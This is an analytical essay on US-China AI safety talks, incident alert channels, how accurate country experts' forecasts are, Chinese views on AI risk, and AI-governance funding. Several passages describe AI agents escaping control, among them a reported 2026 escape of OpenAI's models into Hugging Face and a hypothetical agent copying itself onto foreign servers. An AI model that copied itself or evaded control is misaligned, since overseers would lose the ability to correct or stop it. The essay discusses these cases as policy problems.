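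Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Neither government said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, when EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

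The best public description of what China wanted came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster. Analysts of Chinese trade policy follow it closely because it often carries official messages. In *What the US and China Will Discuss in November's AI Dialogue* (2026), it listed three aims after speaking to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The first was to agree on how to classify risks, including which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. The second was to set rules for reporting incidents, including which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. The third was to place the talks in a wider framework that gives more countries a say.

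That last aim conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control, according to Stan. An American negotiator who knew how much Beijing values the United Nations could have expected this request and prepared a reply. The other two aims are closer to what Washington wanted. Bessent had said the governments hoped to agree on major risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *US and China to Restart AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026).

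### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

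Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement's scope inconsistently. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The difference matters for arms control because the first wording would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile-defence system firing automatically, while the second might cover neither.

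Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is broader but vaguer than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons. Nine days after Trump and Xi met, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but Reuters did not mention a session when it reported his account of the results. Gilad Abiri's *What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026), a column published on the Chinese news site Caixin on November 24, still described the dialogue in a picture caption as scheduled for November. A caption is weak evidence, and officials could have met privately or in the last week of the month.

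The two governments continued to compete throughout. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips days before the summit, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. On his return, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

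### Where the two countries' documents agree

One way to choose topics for official talks is to look for subjects on which China and the United States already think alike. In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, government policies and company reports, mostly from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people rather than foreigners.

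Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages. They labelled each passage with the risk or governance method it discussed, using a modified version of a scheme from CSET at Georgetown University. Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They rated agreement as strong if most or all of the material matched, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

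| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
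| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; legal liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, and only moderate on dangerous capabilities, which matter most to AI safety strategists. American documents focus on how much more an AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already does. CAICT also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but at first it classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Two governments could both report that a model had passed its chemical weapons test even though one had checked whether the model would give forbidden answers and the other had checked whether its answers would help a terrorist.

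Siddiqui and colleagues also found some concern in Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far less than in American ones. Beijing's position has shifted since then, as Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* shows, so a repeat of the study might find more agreement.

The American side has changed even more. Many of the American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues analyzed came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked after they finished. They acknowledged the revocation and expected continuity in other areas, such as export controls and work on international standards.

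Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages in the study but only 22 of the 189 American ones, while the US executive branch wrote 161. Some of the agreement is therefore between Chinese companies and American officials, so it should not be read as a forecast of what the Chinese government would sign. The researchers also did not calculate how consistently different people would have labelled the same passages. The study is more useful for showing where the two sides use the same words differently, which negotiators need to know as much as they need a list of promising topics.

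### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Experts had been meeting unofficially for years before the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. The first meeting, at Ditchley Park in Britain, ended with a call for coordinated global action. The second, in Beijing, produced a list of red lines that no AI should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. Each of the three meetings held by October 2024 produced a joint statement. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also runs a track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger discussed AI risks with Xi in 2023.

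The joint statements show that senior scientists in both countries were willing to sign the same warnings. It is harder to show that the meetings affected what governments did. Singer and colleagues make the best case that they did, tracing how ideas and contacts from international meetings helped Chinese experts build the association, which put those experts in a better position to advise the government. Xue Lan, for example, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Western researchers and later became one of the association's leading figures.

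They are more tentative about whether the group influences China's leaders. They say a speech by Xi suggests it may, but his speechwriters have many other sources of advice. They also think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. By June 2025, the group had not brought about rigorous safety testing of Chinese models. Unofficial dialogue has so far achieved little if judged by new rules for companies.

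Timing can also make unofficial meetings look more effective than they were. Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military uses of AI since 2019, and the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons came in 2024. The discussions may have influenced the statement, but both governments also had their own reasons to make it. Evidence that such meetings succeed often comes mainly from the participants, who have an interest in believing it.

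The clearest link to the official talks is modest. Yuyuan Tantian said it had spoken to central participants in track 2 dialogues before setting out the agenda for November, and that the prospects for cooperation looked better than a few months earlier. That agenda included the reporting of escapes and loss of control, and both subjects resemble the red lines from Beijing. The experts may have supplied these ideas, or the escape of OpenAI's models in July may have been enough to put them on the agenda.

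### What a working channel would need

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company discover on a Saturday that one of their AI agents has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries. The case for warning Washington is technical and doesn't depend on who governs China. The copies could do damage abroad, and American companies may be able to find them fastest.

For the warning to arrive, the company would have to know which Chinese agency to tell, and that agency would need permission to pass on embarrassing news to a rival. American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence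 secretary. Specialists often say Chinese officials stay silent in such cases because they cannot respond until their leaders have settled on a position.

That knowledge should affect how negotiators design the channel. They could ask Beijing to authorise a named office in advance to send a short technical notice, limited to facts about the software, without waiting for a political judgement. They could also hold regular exercises, so that a call would not itself signal a crisis. Engineers designing the channel alone would probably focus on the message's content and assume that somebody would send it.

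The Treasury has a similar problem on the American side. Bessent can reach the president, but the Treasury would also need to pass a warning quickly to people who could act on it, such as cloud companies and the government's own model testers. Someone familiar with Washington would ask who is on duty on weekends and whether that person is allowed to share the warning with private companies.

Technical experts have to decide when the notice is sent and what it contains. "Loss of control" could mean an agent that ignored one instruction, or one that broke out of a test and kept operating for a week. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them, but if it is too high, the alert may come after copies of the software have spread. The notice must also include enough detail to find the software without giving criminals a copy or revealing how the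 company trained it.

The other main topic, testing models before release, depends even more on technical people. Abiri wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Any requirements will refer to tests, but the two countries' tests of dangerous capabilities have measured different things. Trade officials can agree to exchange methods, but they can't tell whether two methods are equivalent. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab could check this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called, by running both sets of tests on the same openly available model and comparing the scores.

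## How often country and security experts are right

Most of the case for specialists in AI strategy assumes that someone who has studied China or nuclear strategy for twenty years is better at predicting what governments will do than an intelligent person who reads the news. Few of the people who make this case have tested that assumption. Psychologists have studied specialists' predictions on other political questions since the 1980s and found that the specialists do not do well.

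### Tetlock's long study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Over 20 years they gave him 82,361 probability estimates, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Each expert divided ten points among the answers, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*.

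Tetlock published the results in 2005 in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, as Gardner and Tetlock (2011) recount in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish better forecasters from worse ones, and specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than experts on other subjects.

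Tetlock found that the experts he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and often called outcomes certain or impossible, predicted worse than chance. Those he called foxes, who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, did modestly better than chance. A planner should therefore be wary of a China specialist who explains everything Beijing does by a single motive, whether that is world domination or fear of disorder.

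Gardner and Tetlock estimate that more knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. But that reader depends on news reporting, and few newspapers explain which Chinese committee drafted an AI standard or what it dropped from the earlier version. The journalists who do mostly rely on the small number of people who read these documents in Chinese.

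Popular summaries of the study also leave out that other people did worse than the experts, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings did much worse. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out easy questions, on which experts would have done much better than the public. His objection matters here because planners can get questions wrong that specialists find easy. For example, anyone who has studied Chinese security law could have told MIRI's treaty drafters that Beijing would resist their whistleblower rules.

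### The intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about events a month to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. Tetlock's team won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and called the best 2% of them superforecasters.

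Someone leaked an early result to the *Washington Post*, and the story spread that superforecasters without secret information had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found a weaker result in the underlying study. The 30% advantage came from the best of many methods for combining forecasts from the whole pool of volunteers, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. When the volunteers and the analysts both used prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, they did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

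Nobody outside the government knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields. One reader of the review, who had written a paper on the subject, pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The reviewers found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Another reader admitted that the belief that generalist forecasters do better on almost any question had become "too much of a community shibboleth" in effective altruism, the movement many AI strategists come from.

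Even a modest difference in accuracy can matter. The tournament scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, then adding the errors for both outcomes. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.5. A forecaster who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time averages 0.48, and one who says 70% and is right 70% of the time averages 0.42. In the earlier choice between racing and a mutual limit, going from 60% to 70% raised the value of advice from nothing to 2 points. Cutting the score of 0.48 by 30% would be like going from 60% to about 79%, so it was worth finding out whether the 30% claim was true of specialists.

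### Forecasts about AI

Strategists also need forecasts of the technology, and specialists have done somewhat better at these. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted AI progress, nuclear risk, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts in their own fields. Both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

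Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems had reached by 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
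| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, saw something similar between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks in the first year. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved and the superforecasters' had not, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Knowing that most things change slowly helps a skilled generalist forecast elections but leads to bad forecasts about a fast-changing technology.

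The superforecasters seem to have learned since. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked people to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts' ratings had risen by 0.20 and superforecasters' by 0.39, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters now expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. For the end of 2026, both groups forecast tasks of about three and a half hours. That already looked low, because on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

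AI systems can now make some of these forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that few of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point about horizons is fair. If asking an AI whether Beijing will announce new chip rules by March is nearly free, a specialist has to be useful for something other than such forecasts.

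### What the scores leave out

Tournament questions need a clear answer within a reasonable time, which the most important questions in AI strategy often lack. For example, nobody can score a forecast that China would have kept to a limit on AI training if Washington had offered one in 2024, because Washington did not offer one. A rival's behavior also depends on what the forecaster's own government does next, which the forecast may influence, whereas a volunteer's guess about an election does not affect the vote.

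Good scores on short-term questions don't help much in choosing whom to trust on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophes later in the century. Simple rules also score well, because most things stay the same in most months. Anyone who had predicted each month since 2022 that the Party's main theory journal would not warn of AI threatening human survival would have been right until November 2026, when the journal published such a warning, and would have missed the one change that mattered.

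Specialists also contribute ideas that are not forecasts, such as borrowing inspection quotas from the Soviet-American missile treaties. Still, these gaps in the evidence don't show that specialists are good at one-off strategic questions. Nobody has measured that, so the evidence has to come from history, where it is easy to pick convenient cases.

### Vietnam and Cuba

Robert McNamara, who oversaw the escalation in Vietnam as American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, made the best-known case for country expertise in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995). He called Southeast Asia "terra incognita" to the people making policy and said the government had no experts who could make up for their ignorance. During the crises over Berlin and Cuba, President Kennedy could consult diplomats such as Llewellyn Thompson and Charles Bohlen, who knew the Soviet leaders well, but McNamara saw nobody comparable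 for Southeast Asia. He blamed the purge of the State Department's best China specialists in the McCarthy years. Without them, he wrote, he had mistaken China's warlike rhetoric for a drive to dominate the region and had underestimated the nationalism of Ho Chi Minh's movement.

The parallel with AI is close, since American strategists are again inferring a Chinese bid for dominance from speeches and from how much is at stake. But McNamara had a reason to blame a lack of experts instead of his own judgement, and the government did have some experts. In August 1963 Paul Kattenburg, a State Department official who had worked on Vietnam for a decade, told a meeting of senior officials that the United States should consider withdrawing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk dismissed the idea, and McNamara agreed with him. Rusk's deputy, George Ball, who was not an Asia specialist, argued at length against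 escalation in 1964 and was right about most of what followed. Washington could therefore have done better by hiring more specialists or by listening to the informed people it already had.

Specialists on the Soviet Union were badly wrong about Cuba in 1962 and very useful less than six weeks later. On 19 September American intelligence analysts judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would not fit Soviet practice. An American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. Kennedy doubted that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would remove them without a public trade for American missiles in Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer, thought Khrushchev would settle for being able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy publicly offered a promise not to invade, and Khrushchev accepted the next day. Kennedy's brother had also secretly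 promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, so nobody can be sure the public offer would have been enough. The specialists failed to predict that Khrushchev would send the missiles, but one of them knew what he could accept without humiliation, which is closer to what a treaty negotiator needs to know.

### Whether China takes AI safety seriously

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, September 2026) describes an argument that Thompson, a journalist, often hears from people in the AI industry, which is that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Many of them preface the last claim with "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…". China experts also disagree about whether China would slow down, and three assessments from 2024 show how widely their views can differ.

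The gloomiest warning came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which said AI catastrophes were especially likely to begin in China. It cited the Chinese Communist Party's record in crises, from the Great Leap Forward to COVID-19, and Chinese attitudes toward risk. In passages quoted in a reply to *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, CNAS wrote that Chinese AI leaders had long been proud of their government's appetite for risk, and that a 2022 Ipsos survey had found the Chinese public the most optimistic in the world about AI. It also argued that countries slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up.

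Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation in Beijing, came close to the opposite view. Its report *State of AI Safety in China* drew on technical papers, experts' statements, regulations, company practice and opinion surveys. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with two of Concordia's leaders, summarises their view that China's government and AI researchers know the risks well and are working on them, and that international coordination is therefore "quite possible". Concordia has better access than any foreign think tank, but it also promotes international cooperation from inside China, so it has reasons to emphasise encouraging evidence and to be careful about criticising Beijing.

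In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) took a position between them. He saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and some officials shared the concern about extreme risks. But he could not tell which risks the leaders had in mind, and he thought they feared falling behind the United States at least as much as they feared those risks. He considered any binding international agreement "a long shot" and suggested watching whether Beijing created a body like the British and American AI safety institutes.

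Sheehan's expectations have held up best, partly because they were the most hedged. China did get something like an institute in February 2025, but it is a network with no evident power over companies. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the September 2026 summit led to further talks but no agreement to slow anything down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China's position was the same. Concordia was right that Chinese officials took the subject more seriously than many Westerners supposed, and the essay in *Qiushi* is further evidence. Moving from awareness to coordination, the next step in Concordia's argument, has proved much harder.

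CNAS's main prediction is almost impossible to test. The best-known escape of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, happened at an American company, but if Chinese authorities suppress news of accidents, outsiders would see no Chinese incidents whether or not any had happened. Part of CNAS's evidence, a 2022 survey, is also a poor guide to Chinese public feeling now, because Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of unemployment caused by AI have risen sharply there over two years.

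The three assessments also addressed different questions. CNAS mostly asked how Chinese institutions behave in a disaster, while Concordia and Sheehan mostly asked what scientists and officials believe. An official may fear losing control of an AI and still hide the accident when it happens. A planner deciding whether to offer Beijing an agreement needs to know about those beliefs, but one designing an alert system also needs to know about behavior in a disaster.

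China's attitudes also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as moving back and forth between control and growth, depending on how Beijing sees its technological and economic position. On that account, a specialist's description of China's attitude can be accurate when written and wrong a year later. Thompson recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and matters enormously. By November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies were becoming AGI-pilled but did not yet think the same way about superintelligence.

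Outsiders can easily misjudge China's reaction to calls for an AI slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow itself down, and two days later the Chinese foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Beijing was also rejecting a plan to keep China behind, since the same essay asked Washington to stop selling it AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Its response therefore does not prove that it is indifferent to the danger. State media took up the theme of containment, and Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw it behind both sides of the American argument. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does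 China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts.

### Why the sources are hard to read

Much of the disagreement comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A rule about AI *anquan* may therefore concern a runaway system, a hacked server or a politically sensitive chatbot answer. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop the spread of forbidden content. For years leaders had also promised AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which in context mostly meant that China should control its own technology. An analyst who counted every such phrase as concern about catastrophe would greatly overestimate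 that concern.

The people who decide Chinese policy rarely explain themselves. Even Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, says that fear about jobs has reached senior Party officials "as best as we can tell". Outsiders therefore rely on what Chinese scientists say in public, which also needs interpreting. Logogram explains that savvy Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party's line and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. They have considerable freedom when the leadership has not settled on a view, so their remarks reveal more before a policy exists. Logogram doubts that talk of AI risk is meant to impress foreigners, because many of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. Some scientists may still be speaking up to join what looks like an international class of far-sighted experts.

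One way to test whether Chinese AI leaders are sincere about safety is to look at where their money and staff go. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, but according to Logogram, his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab, took up AI safety more recently, and his lab does some of the best work in China on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has warned about uncontrollable neural networks since before ChatGPT, and is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

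Specialists can reach different conclusions from the same document. In 2021 Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, which warned that an AI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. Sheehan treats the paper as an early sign that influential people were worried, because Gao advises the government and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo. Logogram read it for its technical content and found it confused, with suggestions that contradict each other from one paragraph to the next. Both readings can be right. A planner needs Sheehan's knowledge to judge whether the warning reached the leadership, and Logogram's to judge whether Chinese researchers had a workable plan. Three years later Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

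### Judging a document's authority

Specialists are reliably better than outsiders at judging how much a Chinese document matters. One example is Sheehan's treatment of the phrase about keeping AI "always under human control." It appeared in September 2021 in ethical norms from an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. He gave it little weight because the norms were non-binding guidance from one ministry. In October 2023 nearly the same words appeared in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which meant the top leadership had endorsed the principle. A few weeks later China signed a declaration on AI risk at the Bletchley Park summit. Sheehan discounted this step, which an outsider might consider the bigger one, because the declaration required nothing and China had been anxious not to lose its seat in international talks.

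The strongest evidence came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which Party leaders set economic and social policy. Its decision called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. This call came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. The follow-up documents differed on the details. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on the safety and controllability of large models.

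An outsider can read all these documents in machine translation, but the translation won't show their rank. Someone who ordered them by how alarming they sound would put the 2021 paper by Gao and Huang first and the plenum decision near the bottom. Even specialists can disagree about the rank of a document such as the *Qiushi* essay, and they differ in how far they trust any text without a rule behind it. In 2024 Sheehan advised waiting to see what the government did. The clearest sign would be a regulation requiring Chinese developers to test their models for the dangers these documents describe.

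## What funders have paid for

Grants help Sheehan follow Chinese AI policy closely. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety, gave the Carnegie Endowment $597,717 in 2022 for a two-year project he led on international AI governance. In April 2025 it recommended another $443,732 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

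The two grants total $1.04 million, or about $260,000 per year of funding. In January 2019 the same funder gave more than fifty times that total to launch one think tank, CSET at Georgetown University. Some of the larger grants also paid for China work, so this contrast doesn't by itself show that AI safety funders have neglected China.

### Open Philanthropy's policy grants

The table sorts 21 of Open Philanthropy's AI grants to policy organisations by the kind of work they supported.

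| Type of work | Recipients | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-specific | Carnegie Endowment, for Sheehan's project ($1.0m) | $1.0m | 0.6% |
| Security-policy institutions | CSET ($101.9m), RAND ($32.0m), Center for a New American Security ($13.5m), Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation ($0.4m), Center for Strategic and International Studies ($0.1m) | $147.9m | 90.1% |
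| General AI governance | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($11.5m), Rethink Priorities ($2.7m), Effective Institutions Project ($0.4m), Yale University ($0.3m), Wilson Center ($0.3m) | $15.2m | 9.3% |

The table leaves out several earlier grants to organisations in its last row, and all of Open Philanthropy's support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Even if the missing grants tripled the general governance total, the China-specific share would still be about half a percent. The table also leaves out technical safety grants, so these are shares of policy money only. One technical grant of $709,567, larger than either of Sheehan's, let the MATS training programme support up to ten mentors and scholars for longer.

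Most of the figures come from the funders' own records. The exceptions include the figure for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, a copy of the funder's database. Most of the Stanford figure also comes from Longterm Wiki, from an entry that failed the site's own check.

The borderline cases matter more than these gaps. The Carnegie grants count as China-specific because Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy, although neither grant's stated purpose mentions China. CSET counts as a security institution, although its founding team included people with China experience. William Hannas had been the lead China science and technology analyst at the CIA's open-source branch, and Helen Toner had lived in Beijing to study the Chinese AI industry.

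Funding for RAND is the hardest to classify. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists four uses for a gift of $10.5 million: a new research centre for China studies, a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a research fund. Good Ventures lists the same four uses for a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025. Neither record shows how much went to each use.

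If a quarter of those two gifts went to the China centre, China-specific work would rise to 2.6% of the total. If a fifth of CSET's money also went to analysts of China, the share would be about 15%. Both fractions are guesses, but they show that the share depends mainly on how two large institutions spent their money, rather than on grants to named China specialists.

### Why so much money went to security institutions

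Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) gives the reasons for the center's founding grant. Open Philanthropy expected governments to make large decisions about AI whose effects would depend on details nobody could foresee, and it wanted officials to have good advice when they made them. It also thought American security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could lead to arms races.

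That plan included China, since CSET intended to assess technology in countries that interested American policymakers, but its main purpose was to inform and influence Washington. The funder worried that the grant might be premature and that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI as a security matter.

Much of the money was also tied to Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency who founded CSET and later became president of RAND. Open Philanthropy's RAND gifts went to projects that Matheny chose. Together with CSET's founding grant, they come to $87 million, more than half the total in the table. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it would reconsider its support if Matheny left CSET. He went to the White House in 2021, but that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million, so it had evidently come to value the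 institution as well.

This suggests a less strategic explanation for the imbalance. Open Philanthropy may have backed a leader it trusted, and nobody with comparable standing may have proposed an equally large centre for the study of Chinese AI. When Matheny had money to spend freely at RAND, he chose China studies as one of four things to fund. Open Philanthropy has also paid for knowledge of China in other fields. It gave the Carnegie Endowment $613,380 to study Chinese and Indian views of biosecurity, according to Good Ventures, more than it gave for either stage of Sheehan's project.

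### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows a fuller comparison because it covers all $34.3 million of a funding round. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The table sorts the 88 awards roughly by what each organisation does.

| Type of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China-specific (Oxford China Policy Lab) | $0.7m | 2% |
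| Security-policy institutions (RAND) | $1.0m | 3% |
| General AI governance | $14.9m | 43% |
| Technical safety | $8.2m | 24% |
| Everything else, such as biosecurity and journalism | $9.5m | 28% |

MIRI's $1.6 million counts as governance here because of its work on a treaty. Counting it as technical safety instead would move about five percentage points from the governance row to the technical safety row. About $2 million in the last row went to projects that are hard to classify, some of which may be technical.

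The Oxford China Policy Lab's $719,000 is a small share of the round but nearly twice the average award. Three groups of evaluators assessed applications, one with a broad remit, one focused on fairness and one on freedom. Only nine of the 88 awards, including the Lab's, drew money from all three. The evaluators therefore seem to have been willing to fund China work, and the small total for such work may reflect a lack of applicants. Tallinn will pay $239,000 of the Lab's award only if other donors contribute too.

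The Future of Life Institute has paid to train new specialists through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which offer five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. The institute lists five fellows, including Kristy Loke, who co-wrote the 2025 article that found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Five full stipends would cost about $1 million over five years, before tuition, roughly what Open Philanthropy has spent on Sheehan's project. The institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses its fellowships, and has given no date for reopening.

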